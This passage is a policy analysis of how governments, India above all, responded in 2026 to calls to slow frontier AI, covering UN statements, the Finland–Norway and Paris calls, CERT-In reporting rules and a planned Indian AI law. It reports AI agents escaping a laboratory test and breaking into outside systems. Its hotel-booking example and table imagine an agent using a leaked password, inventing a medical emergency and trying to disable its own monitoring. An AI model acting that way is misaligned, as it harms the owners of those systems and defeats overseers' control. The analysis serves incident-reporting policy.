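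In his reported remarks, Fu did not offer to slow down. The open-source models he recommended would also make a slowdown harder to enforce, since nobody can recall them once they are released. The policy suits China, whose companies publish some of the best open-weight models and would gain users if American companies held back. But China did accept that other countries should help make the rules. That appeals to a country that depends on American models and remembers the events of June. Shared rules would do little about the dangers Amodei described, though, unless they applied to the most capable models.

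The two governments did reach a narrow deal on AI incidents. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as one of three levels at which governments were working that week. The others were coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's processes, which are open to every country.

A deal about incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, though it wouldn't slow AI development. Suppose AI agents escaped from a test at an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese electricity company. Chinese engineers would see an attack coming from American computers, and their government might reasonably assume that the US government had ordered it. A quick message explaining the accident could stop the Chinese government from retaliating. Each honest report would also build a little trust between the two governments, which they would need for any joint slowdown later.

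A deal between two countries offers no such protection to a third. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia is in much the same position as India, since it uses frontier models but does not build them. Two days earlier, India's ministry sources had said that the trouble was coming from frontier models. The Australian case supports that claim, but it weakens their suggestion that a country behind the frontier has little to do about such trouble.

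### Argentina and Nigeria

Two governments without frontier developers opposed restraint for reasons unrelated to China. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects their statements and those of nine others.

Javier Milei, Argentina's president, objected on principle, saying that letting governments control innovation in AI meant giving some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He promised that Argentina would not regulate before problems arose, and offered tax incentives and limited liability for companies operating with AI agents.

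If limited liability means a cap on what such a company must pay for harm, it would remove one of the better arguments against regulation, Zuckerberg's claim that laboratories need no outside brake because they already face legal liability. If an agent destroyed records worth $100 million and the law capped its operator's liability at $10 million, the victim would bear $90 million of the loss, and the operator would have much less reason to test the agent properly. A country can rely on liability instead of rules, but weakening both at once is risky, especially for agents, which had broken into other organisations' systems that summer.

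In a statement delivered for President Bola Tinubu, Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, complained about the fear surrounding AI. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia", he said. He accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but expected it to transform healthcare, education, farming, government and productivity.

Nigeria's statement comes closest of all the foreign statements to the reasoning behind India's applications-first policy. Both governments were thinking mainly of clinics, schools and farms. But Shettima suggested that people were exaggerating the danger, while India's ministry sources accepted that frontier models were causing trouble and denied only that Indian research contributed. Nigeria also objected to something broader than Amodei's proposal, which would still let a hospital in Lagos use any existing model.

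### The Finland–Norway call

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text of the call that the two Nordic countries launched. It begins with the benefits of AI, then explains why its signatories were worried. AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks.

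The signatories made three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These would include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
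3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models cross agreed thresholds of capability.

None of these would directly limit the speed of development, though the third comes closest. If evaluators found that a new model could carry out a large cyberattack without human help, for instance, the institution might call governments together to decide what to do. The text does not propose giving the institution the power to stop the developer. As its title suggests, the text calls for control, and a government could sign it while rejecting both a pause and pacing.

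The first request asks companies to make testing mandatory, but a company can drop a rule it imposed on itself, so a lasting obligation would have to come from a government. The United States, where most frontier laboratories are based, did not sign. The signatories could still require tests of any model sold in their own countries, and developers would probably accept this to keep their customers there.

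Tests before release would still miss some of the danger. The July attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test, and one of the systems involved was not on sale. Independent evaluators could have helped only if they had been inside the company and able to watch its agents at work, as Amodei later proposed. The call's phrase "sufficient access" could include this, or it could mean a few days with a finished model.

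Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories included rich Western countries such as Canada, Germany and Australia, but also Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed 21 countries and the Commission. *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (Perspektif, 2026) put the total at 26 countries on 25 September, still without the United States or China.

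Indian ministry sources had pointed to India's distance from the frontier, but Kenya and South Africa are further away and still asked for more control over frontier AI. Their leaders evidently thought that countries which only use frontier models have an interest in how others develop them, and they could say so without giving up any AI research.

The European Union already had a law it could build on. Its AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents. Training Sarvam's larger model took about one-fourteenth as many operations as the threshold, so a rule like this can cover the largest American models without holding back latecomers such as India.

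### France, Britain and the Paris Call

France did not sign the Finland–Norway call at its launch, but it used its month as president of the Security Council to arrange the meeting of 23 September. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI was a matter of international security because it was making dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the Council that AI capabilities must develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to 尚 and 谭.

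If governments applied that principle strictly, it would require pacing, because developers of a new model would have to wait until evaluators could judge whether it was safe. But Barrot's statement, like the executives' posts of 12 September, gives no way to tell when understanding has caught up.

Barrot argued for international rules by comparing AI with the early atomic age, when countries had to regulate a new technology to benefit from it safely. Vaishnaw had also brought up nuclear technology the week before, to explain why users find AI's dangers hard to picture. Both comparisons are reasonable, but India's leads to protecting people from the products they use, while France's leads to monitoring the laboratories that develop new models.

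Britain took up the matter mainly through the G20, which it will lead in 2027. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that the technology companies were saying it "cannot be left to them to prevent disaster". ABC News reported that he wanted the G20 to agree on a single set of global standards for safe development. He also argued that countries would get AI's great benefits only with regulation. India's finance ministry economists had recommended the opposite order, with binding obligations last.

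On 12 November Britain and Norway agreed to work more closely together on AI, including its security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further in a speech on 30 November, published by the Prime Minister's Office. He called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He said Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" at the G20, covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

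Burnham shared the July signatories' worry about automated AI research, but the four subjects of the proposed compact do not include a limit on it. Britain has more reason than most countries to be careful about what it says, because Google DeepMind, though owned by an American company, has its headquarters in London, and a rule that slowed it down would affect Britain.

In Paris on 9 November, governments and companies signed the Paris Call, pledging to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). The Next Web counted six countries and ten companies among the signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

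The Paris Call is weaker on testing than the September text. Finland and Norway had asked for mandatory testing, but the Paris text promises outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines. In exchange, it has the signatures of companies that build frontier models. A government that wants to know whether a new model can plan a cyberattack needs the developer's cooperation, so a vague promise from OpenAI may be worth more than a firm demand from a country where OpenAI has no laboratory. But that promise will be worth very little if each company decides for itself when testing is appropriate.

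### Pakistan's condition

Pakistan used its temporary seat on the Security Council to address the pace of frontier AI directly. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, said his country took the calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", meaning a way for a few countries or companies to control access to the technology. Jahangir and Hendrix call this a middle position.

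Some ways of slowing the frontier would also shut other countries out. Anthropic, for example, wanted Washington to block sales of the most advanced chips to adversaries. A country that cannot buy chips cannot train models or run large ones in its own data centres, however harmless its plans. If pacing relied on such measures, or on orders like the one on Fable 5, poorer countries would lose access while the companies that caused the alarm continued to improve their models.

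Governments could slow the leaders without doing this by limiting only the largest training runs and requiring inspectors inside the companies that conduct them, while leaving everyone else free to buy chips and use existing models. They could also share the tools for testing models, so that a ministry in Islamabad or Nairobi need not rely on a Californian company's word that a model is safe. The Finland–Norway call had already asked for access to expertise and trusted evaluation in every region, and its signatories wanted to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries". Pakistan's concern and the European proposals are therefore fairly easy to combine.

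Many of the governments that did not discuss speed were concerned with access. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, said the digital divide must not become an AI divide and asked for technology transfer and affordable access. South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo linked their claims to a share in AI with the minerals they supply for it, including Congo's cobalt. They sought leverage from these minerals, much as some Indian commentators had sought it from the size of India's market.

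Malaysia's complaint applies more closely to India. Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, said developing countries could not simply host data centres while others made the decisions, according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). He wanted them to become "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets", and pointed to the water, energy and land that data centres use. Economists at India's finance ministry had worried in January about the same demands on resources.

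### A treaty or a UN framework

Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the president of Türkiye, asked for a UN convention on AI, saying that a common legal framework was "long overdue". His foreign minister had also signed the Finland–Norway call, so Türkiye was asking for a treaty in addition to testing and verification. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that every state should have the chance to shape the rules for AI because it will affect them all.

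A convention would bind only the states that joined it. If the United States stayed out, a rule on frontier training would not cover most of the companies that the July and September calls were about. The convention could still be useful, for instance by giving its members common conditions for buying and using American models, but it would then influence those companies through their customers.

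Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Alexander Lepkin, agreed that humans must control AI, but said each country should decide on its own controls. He wanted international talks to remain between governments and to proceed by consensus, 尚 and 谭 report. Any government can block a proposal under consensus, so the resulting rules would probably suit the least willing participant.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, named runaway AI as one of three existential threats shortly before the General Assembly opened. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November he called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. A year is very short for the UN, where negotiations on far simpler subjects can take a decade.

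The framework may still come too late. In September, Amodei feared that a dangerous swarm of agents could be possible in six to twelve months, or between March and September 2027. The next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and Switzerland will host an AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June. Guterres's deadline for the framework is in November. If Amodei's estimate is anywhere near right, the first such swarm could appear before the framework, which is a practical argument for starting with smaller agreements on testing and incidents.

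### What India said in New York, and at BRICS

S. Jaishankar, the foreign minister, spoke for India at the United Nations. He made his first remarks on AI on 22 September, the day after the ministry's sources gave their answer, at a meeting he chaired of foreign ministers from the Global South. He said that AI must not create new divides, as Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026) reported. He also asked the group to make its concerns heard through the international bodies it already belonged to, according to Outlook India's *'Need Greater Inclusion'* (2026).

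Jaishankar defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" in his speech to the General Assembly on 26 September, saying that each could do so by developing its own models and deciding how to use them. IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026) says he wanted countries to be free to set their own priorities instead of following a single path. He said AI could empower people and help solve problems on a large scale, and that India meant to include it in its partnerships with other developing countries. He also thought people's misuse of AI was sharpening bias and weakening mutual respect.

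This extended the applications-first approach to foreign policy. It protects India's freedom to build modest models in its own languages. It is also an argument against an American order like the one in June, and against any future proposal that would let only today's leaders train large models.

Taken literally, however, the principle lets every country develop the models that suit its goals. The United States could then develop its own as fast as it likes, and India would have no obvious ground to object. Fu had told the Council that countries should choose their own AI technology, and Lepkin had told it that they should choose their own controls. Governments that oppose outside inspection of their laboratories would find Jaishankar's wording useful.

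India could keep the right without this consequence by holding that each nation may develop its own models as long as it prevents them from breaking into other nations' systems and lets somebody check. A country's right to build factories on its own land is limited in a similar way, since it doesn't entitle the country to poison a river that flows into its neighbour. Jaishankar did not add such a condition in his published remarks on national choice.

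He came closer to it at a smaller session on AI and maritime security, which he chaired with the Greek foreign minister. He said AI could help with search and rescue and make ports more resilient, but could also enable cyberattacks on ships, communication networks and undersea infrastructure. He also said greater autonomy raises questions about who carried out an attack and who is accountable, and leaves people less time to decide. He wanted more transparency, technical cooperation and measures to build confidence between states, according to IANS's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026).

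All of those reasons apply to OpenAI's agents as well as to autonomous ships, since OpenAI itself took about two months to work out what its agents had done. India was already asking for international transparency where AI threatens shipping. Asking for the same where a laboratory's test can threaten anyone with an internet connection would be a small extension of that request.

India did not help launch the Finland–Norway call, and there is no sign that it joined it later or signed the Paris Call. Its absence from the Security Council meeting is less revealing, because India had no seat on the Council that year. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes a meeting of Council members, experts and company heads, and the reports of the speeches do not mention India.

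India had an earlier chance to take a position when it hosted the BRICS summit on 12 and 13 September. The leaders adopted the New Delhi Declaration on the day Amodei published his essay, so they could hardly have been responding to it. Zhang (2026) reported in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* that they recognised that AI offers "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development. According to IANS, Jaishankar told the maritime session that the declaration stressed democratic access to AI resources, secure and trustworthy systems, investment in people, and the use of AI for growth and social good.

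The declaration, which Mithun MK had criticised for its lack of restraint, may not reflect what India would have said alone. The Chinese text, BRICS's *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（全文）* (2026), lists consensus among the group's principles, and India would have struggled to get two fellow members, China and Russia, to accept a sentence about foreign inspection of laboratories.

BRICS membership did not prevent India from signing the Finland–Norway call, since South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, which are also members, signed it eight days after the summit ended. India was not avoiding joint statements in general either. During the same UN week, it supported a declaration on multilateralism and UN reform with the European Union, Australia, Canada and Kenya, all of which also backed the call on frontier AI. That declaration was not specifically about AI, so signing it did not hurt India's standing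 in Washington. Supporting mandatory tests of American models might have, at a time when India was still relying on a spoken assurance that trusted partners would keep their access.

### How the positions compare

The table gives each government's position as its representatives described it in these months. "Frontier developers" refers to companies that build some of the most capable models in the world.

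| Government | Has frontier developers | View of slowing | Instrument proposed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Against | National control; no new global body | Slowing could help China |
| China | Close behind | No offer to slow | Shared governance; open-source models | Countries should choose freely |
| Argentina | No | Against restraint | No regulation in advance | Governments should not limit creation |
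| Nigeria | No | Against a fearful approach | None stated | AI can help development |
| Finland, Norway and co-signatories | No | No explicit limit on speed | Testing, incident reports, possible UN institution | Risks may outrun control |
| France | No | Development must match understanding | International rules through the UN | AI spreads dangerous expertise |
| Britain | Google DeepMind, American-owned | No explicit limit on speed | G20 standards and "Manchester Compact" | Companies cannot prevent disaster alone |
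| Pakistan | No | Open to pacing, with a condition | Pacing that keeps access open | A few could control the technology |
| Türkiye | No | No explicit limit on speed | UN convention | A common legal framework is overdue |
| India | No | No reason to pause its own work | National choice; domestic reporting and regulation | Its work is not at the frontier |

India and the United States both declined to slow down, but for opposite reasons. The American government thinks its companies are ahead and must stay there, while sources in India's ministry thought Indian developers were too far behind for the question to concern them. A reliable promise from China to slow down would remove much of the American reason but not India's. If India developed a very capable model, such as a future system for cyber defence, that would undermine its own reason, with little effect on the American one.

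Together, the two answers leave nobody responsible. The leader cannot slow down because others might catch up, and the followers need not say anything because they are not leading. The July signatories had described the leader's problem and asked for international tools to solve it. Countries such as India can help build those tools, but the ministry's answer suggested that India would leave the work to others.

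India did not share the American position. Kratsios opposed new structures for governing AI globally, while Jaishankar wanted developing countries to have a larger voice in international bodies. The two countries' interests also diverge over access to chips and models. A policy of staying ahead of rivals gives Washington a reason to restrict both whenever it thinks they might reach the wrong hands, and such a decision has already hurt India.

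India's position has more in common with Pakistan's, despite the two countries' rivalry. Both fear that a few powerful countries and companies will decide who may use advanced AI, and neither has a frontier developer to protect. Pakistan concluded that it should discuss pacing and say what it would not accept, while India defended its freedom to develop its own models without saying whether others should slow down.

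Pakistan's approach is better suited than India's to getting what both countries want. If the United States, China and a few companies ever negotiate limits, they will decide how to treat existing models, chips and smaller developers. A country that has already accepted the idea of pacing can offer its support in return for protected access, but the negotiators have no reason to seek support from a country that says the matter does not concern it.

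The comparison with Pakistan makes India seem more indifferent than it may be, because India's ministry sources were answering reporters' questions about Indian research, while Dar was speaking for his government at a meeting about international security. Pakistan also risked less by speaking up, because India has many more developers and software companies that rely on American models.

The Finland–Norway text offered India a way to avoid that difficulty. It calls for testing and shared reports but doesn't call on anyone to stop, so India could have signed it and still told its own laboratories to carry on. It also mentions the gap between countries that Jaishankar had talked about. Many of the same requests will probably come up in 2027 at the G20, where India will have a seat.

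## From incident reporting to a proposed AI law, September to December 2026

In September the ministry responded to safety concerns with incident reporting and regulation rather than a pause. The reporting duty dates from 2022, before companies used AI agents for much. The regulation consisted mostly of voluntary guidelines, but by late October Vaishnaw wanted an AI law.

### The six-hour rule

The main reporting rule of the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), part of the IT ministry, is in its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022). Every company, data centre, service provider, government organisation and intermediary (a business that hosts or carries other people's content) must report a listed incident within six hours of noticing it or hearing about it. They can report by email, phone or fax.

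Before 2022, organisations had to report only "within a reasonable time", according to Hunton's *India to require cybersecurity incident reporting within six hours*. CERT-In also expanded the list of reportable incidents from 11 to 20, as the law firm Linklaters noted in *India new and onerous cyber security framework and breach reporting obligations*.

Organisations must keep logs of their computer systems for 180 days, inside India, and hand them over with any report. That period would have covered the two months OpenAI needed to reconstruct what its agents had done. CERT-In can also order a company to supply information, in near real time if necessary, and the law allows it to seek punishment for those who refuse. After receiving a report, CERT-In assigns a tracking number, analyses the incident and advises on containing it, according to Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya (2026) in *Cybersecurity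 2026*.

### When an agent breaks into someone else's system

Suppose a travel company in Hyderabad uses an AI agent to find cheap hotel rooms. A hotel chain's website blocks the agent for sending too many requests. The agent then finds a password that one of the chain's programmers left in public code, logs in to the booking database, and copies the prices along with some guests' records.

At least two of CERT-In's 20 categories fit this case: unauthorised access to IT systems or data, and data breach. The categories describe what happened to a system, regardless of whether a person or a program did it or whether anyone intended it. The ministry's sources were therefore right that the duty already covers agents that break in. The only category that mentions AI covers attacks and suspicious activity affecting AI systems. It would clearly apply if somebody hacked the travel company's agent,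 but it adds little when the agent hacks another system.

Under CERT-In's rule, both companies would have to report the incident, because it covers any organisation that notices an incident, including the one whose software caused it. But the travel company has an obvious reason to keep quiet, and the hotel chain may never learn that the intruder was an AI agent.

Late detection would delay these reports too. If the agent breaks in at 10 p.m. on a Friday and the hotel's staff notice at 9 a.m. on Monday, their report is due by 3 p.m., 65 hours after the break-in. If nobody at the travel company checks what the agent has been doing, the company's deadline starts only when somebody tells it about the break-in.

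Small changes to the story make the duty much less certain:

| What the agent does | Closest category | Must anyone report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Logs in with a password it found and copies guests' records | Unauthorised access; data breach | Yes |
| Looks for weak points in the hotel's network but fails to get in | Scanning or probing, which covers only "critical" networks | Doubtful for an ordinary hotel |
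| Uses a login the hotel gave the travel company, and cancels other guests' bookings | Unauthorised access, if exceeding a task counts | Unclear |
| Invents a medical emergency to obtain a refund | None that clearly fits | Probably not |
| Tries to switch off its own monitoring during a company test, and fails | None that clearly fits | Probably not |

Failed attempts would be worth knowing about, because an agent that tried and failed to switch off its monitoring might succeed later. Similarly, airlines report near misses as well as crashes because the same mistake often comes before both.

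CERT-In would also struggle to see patterns in the reports it did receive, because the Directions do not require companies to say whether an AI system was involved, which model it ran on or what permissions it had. If a fault in one American model made ten Indian companies' agents misbehave in the same week, CERT-In could receive ten reports of unauthorised access with no indication that they shared a cause.

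### Tighter norms, mostly in the form of advice

CERT-In had published three documents that spring that bear on the tightening of reporting rules the sources described.

On 26 April CERT-In issued a high-severity advisory, "Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks". According to Khaitan & Co's *Frontier AI Risk Defence* (2026), the advisory is addressed to small firms and individual users as well as large organisations.

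A month later, CERT-In published its *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026). It advises organisations to limit what an agent may do, monitor it continuously, log its actions, and be able to override it or shut it down in an emergency. The travel company could have prevented the break-in by following this advice, for instance by allowing its agent to use only a fixed list of public websites. The blueprint also recommends fixing known, actively exploited flaws in internet-facing systems within 12 hours where feasible.

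The closest match to the sources' description is CERT-In's *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements for Original Equipment Manufacturers* (2026), dated 10 June. Under the guidelines, companies that supply hardware, software and cloud services to Indian customers should tell CERT-In and affected customers about serious flaws in their products immediately, without waiting for an attack. After an attack, they should send a first notice as early as possible and later a detailed analysis covering the root cause, the method of attack, the state of repairs and the steps to prevent a repeat. If the attackers used AI or gained administrator access, the companies should keep sending updates until the repairs are complete.

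The guidelines cover norms, timing and content, but nearly every sentence uses "should". The only firm deadline they give is the six-hour one from 2022. The ministry's sources may have meant these guidelines or a later revision of the Directions. Only a change to the Directions would create a new legal duty. None of the three spring documents adds a reportable category for an agent that exceeds its task.

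Advice can still have some legal force. Khaitan & Co expects regulators to increasingly treat preparation for AI incidents as a minimum standard. The firm sells compliance work, so it has an interest in that prediction, but the prediction is reasonable because a company that ignored a high-severity warning would find its conduct hard to defend after a breach. The ministry has also tried to make more of its advice binding. AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026) describes draft rules, first published in March, under which online intermediaries would have to follow the ministry's written advisories or risk losing safe harbour, their protection from liability for what users post. The rules were still a draft on 1 July.

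India's financial regulators went further. The securities regulator, SEBI, warned market firms on 5 May about AI tools that find software flaws, naming Anthropic's Mythos, and set up a task force on AI-related cyber risks. In early June the Reserve Bank of India gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of the gaps in their defences against frontier AI (Nadkarni 2026, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*). Both regulators were treating frontier models as an Indian problem more than three months before the ministry's sources responded to the calls to slow down.

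### The governance guidelines and the AI Safety Institute

The IT ministry released the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. They set out seven principles: trust, putting people first, innovation over restraint, fairness, accountability, systems that people can understand, and safety with resilience. Other things being equal, the guidelines favour responsible innovation over precautionary restraint. Officials who, ten months later, saw no reason to pause were therefore applying a published principle.

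AZB & Partners classify the guidelines as advisory, so a company breaks no law by ignoring them. When they came out, Krishnan said that "regulation is not the priority today" if the country wanted to put innovation first, but that the government would legislate if the need arose, as Aryan reported in Business Standard. On 19 December 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha that India did not need a single AI law covering all sectors at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The government expected to manage most risks through the Information Technology Act, data-protection law and the regulators of individual industries.

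This works best where an industry has a strong regulator. Under SEBI's rules of February 2025, firms such as stock exchanges and market intermediaries are responsible for any AI tool they use and answer to investors for the consequences of relying on its output. A broker whose AI system misleads clients is therefore responsible even if another company built the system. But if an AI agent copied a hotel chain's guest records, the chain would have to work out its legal position from general laws that Parliament passed before such agents existed.

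The guidelines also proposed three new bodies: an AI Governance Group, an expert committee on technology and policy, and an AI Safety Institute. Vaishnaw had announced the institute in January 2025 as a hub that would share work among universities and other research centres. It is meant to study AI risks, develop tests and standards, and work with similar institutes abroad.

The government does not appear to have published a separate budget or staff count for the institute. The IndiaAI Mission's original budget allotted ₹20.46 crore (about $2.5 million) over five years to all of its work on safe and trusted AI, or 0.2 per cent of the total. Sarvam's computing subsidy was almost five times as large. A small research programme can still do useful work, and testing a finished model costs far less than training one. But specialists who can examine a frontier model are scarce and expensive, and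 American laboratories compete for them.

The projects are also modest. They include deepfake detection, privacy, bias and risk assessment, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). In March the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) reported that officials were considering further projects on watermarking and stress testing. Much of this work could help a court decide whether a video is genuine, but the government could not yet use it to find out whether a new American or Chinese model can break into a power company's systems, which is the kind of question foreign safety institutes try to answer.

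### From guidelines to a law

The government began to change its mind about a law well before the September calls. On 11 June Vaishnaw told PTI that India needed a law specifically for AI, because the world had changed so much since the Information Technology Act of 2000. Nadkarni, who works on digital governance at the software company Persistent Systems, thought this seemed to contradict the earlier policy and wondered whether the government would simply include AI in its planned revision of the 2000 act.

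Krishnan said on 3 July that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Centre Mulls Separate AI Regulation* (2026). The newspaper linked his remarks to online fraud and deepfakes. He would not give a date for a bill, since officials can draft one but do not decide when it reaches Parliament.

Both men spoke before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Vaishnaw spoke a day before the American order on Fable 5. Neither event can have started the shift towards a law, though both may have strengthened it.

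On 8 October, at the launch of a World Bank report on AI, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. He said its most important subject would be "safety related to AI use". He also talked at length about deepfakes, which he said lure people into believing and doing wrong things. According to Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* (2026), the paper would also cover psychological risks, training workers and making sure that nobody is left behind.

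Aryan (2026) reported in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* that, as a further safeguard, the government would draw up a list of startups and companies approved to bid for AI projects in central and state departments, so that it could define how those departments use AI safely. This could take effect sooner than a law because a government can set conditions for its own purchases.

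Vaishnaw argued that India could not regulate AI "by just having a law" and needed a techno-legal approach, in which technical tools perform some of the functions of a legal rule. India's deepfake rules, in force since 20 February 2026, are the best working example. According to AZB & Partners, a service for creating artificial images, sound or video must label its output and embed information that identifies the tool. A large social network must ask users whether an upload is artificial, check the answer by technical means, and label the material before publishing it. It has three hours to remove unlawful content after an official or court order, and two hours for some sensitive material, such as intimate images published without consent. A platform that fails in these duties can lose its safe harbour.

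Someone who runs an open-weight video model on a home computer can get around the method by leaving out the label and lying about the upload. The social network then has to detect the fake itself. This becomes harder as the models that make fakes improve, so how well even a deepfake rule works depends on how fast the best models advance.

For agents, a similar law could require an identity that websites can check, a permanent log, and an emergency stop. CERT-In already recommends the log and the stop. Under such a law, an authority could ask for the log after a break-in to find out what the agent had done, instead of relying on the memory of the company's staff.

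Vaishnaw wanted industry to take primary responsibility for dealing with AI's risks. The company that makes a product is usually best placed to fix it, so this is a sensible start. But OpenAI took a week to notice its agents' July attack, so a law that leaves most of the work to companies would still need outside inspectors.

On 23 October, Vaishnaw said AI's risks had crossed a threshold that called for a law. He also urged the countries with the world's three or four leading AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology, EconoTimes reported, which the ministry's sources had not mentioned in September. He may have been counting India, which a Stanford University index of national AI activity has placed third. The index measures factors such as research and talent, so India can rank high without having a frontier model. But if Vaishnaw wants India to help set the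 principles, he has accepted that it has a say in how other countries test their models.

### What industry and digital-rights groups would be likely to contest

In early December, industry and digital-rights groups still had no draft to respond to. Earlier disputes give some idea of what they would object to.

On 1 March 2024, the IT ministry advised companies to get its permission before deploying certain AI models in India. This was the closest the government came to controlling models before release. According to Carnegie India (2024), the advisory shocked the industry and drew sharp criticism, and the ministry withdrew it. The ministry issued a replacement on 15 March. Carnegie India attributed the government's uneven approach partly to disagreement among officials, with the IT ministry preferring light regulation. Companies would probably fight any proposal in the new paper to bring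 back permission before release, even one limited to the most capable models.

Besides the six-hour deadline, CERT-In's 2022 Directions required providers of virtual private networks, which hide a user's location and browsing, to keep customers' names, addresses and contact details for at least five years. Digital-rights groups objected to this rule, which the Internet Freedom Foundation in Delhi criticised as surveillance, and several foreign providers removed their servers from India. A law that made companies log every action of an AI agent would raise the same concern, because the log would also record what the user asked for. The government could reduce the problem by limiting how long companies keep logs and who may read them.

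### The delay in December

Vaishnaw had promised a paper within a month, but none had appeared when that month ended on 8 November. On 6 December Hindustan Times reported that the ministry had attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. The newspaper connected the delay with global concern about AI and encryption.

Encryption protects India's digital payments and its citizens' records. On 30 November, Anthropic published a new attack, found by one of its internal models, on some of the mathematics behind encryption designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The Record, a security news site, reported that cryptographers did not consider Anthropic's attack a threat to the encryption standards in use. It also reported that US officials were urging a faster switch to newer encryption because of separate, unpublished discoveries.

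The ministry's explanation deserves some suspicion, because its AI papers are often late. In September 2025 Vaishnaw promised the governance guidelines by the 28th, according to PTI's *India's AI safety push* (2025). They came out 38 days late. Another government committee finished its first paper on AI and copyright in December 2025 and promised a second within two months, but had still not prepared it in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). A four-week delay to a paper on a new law would be unremarkable even if no laboratory had released anything.

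Still, the explanation fits what the government had been doing since April. Besides the warnings from CERT-In and the financial regulators, the ministry had begun to use frontier models to test critical Indian software. Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, reported on 6 July that the ministry was relying on alternatives to Anthropic's Mythos 5 because of the American restrictions. It was also speeding up work on Indian "frontier" models, though these may not have been at the frontier. The ministry was already testing software with frontier models, so it knew that their capabilities mattered to India.

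The October announcements are best understood as completing the September position, since a law on the use of AI is one way to address safety without a pause. In the reports of his October speeches, Vaishnaw did not propose limiting model training in India or ask anyone else to stop.

The December explanation revises one part of that position, because by delaying an Indian law over frontier AI, officials treated frontier AI as India's concern too. If the delay was routine and the ministry used frontier AI as a convenient reason, the explanation is weaker evidence of a change of view, but the warnings of April to June would still show that frontier models affected India.

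The delay also gives India a practical interest in slower progress in frontier AI, which would make it easier for the ministry to finish a law before the facts behind it changed. The ministry published the first draft of its deepfake rules on 22 October 2025, and the final version took effect 121 days later, even though it only amended existing rules and did not need a vote in Parliament. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra in about two months. At that rate, several generations of models could easily come out while a bill went through consultation and parliamentary debate.

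Waiting for the technology to settle is therefore a poor strategy. The ministry could publish a paper on the risks it already understands and put the technical details in rules, which it can update more quickly than an act. CERT-In could close the gap in incident reporting sooner, while the ministry is still drafting the law, by adding a category for AI agents that exceed their tasks and asking organisations to identify the model in each report. It could follow the process it used for the 2022 Directions. It held a consultation in March of that year, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022*, issued the Directions at the end of April and gave organisations 60 days before they took effect.
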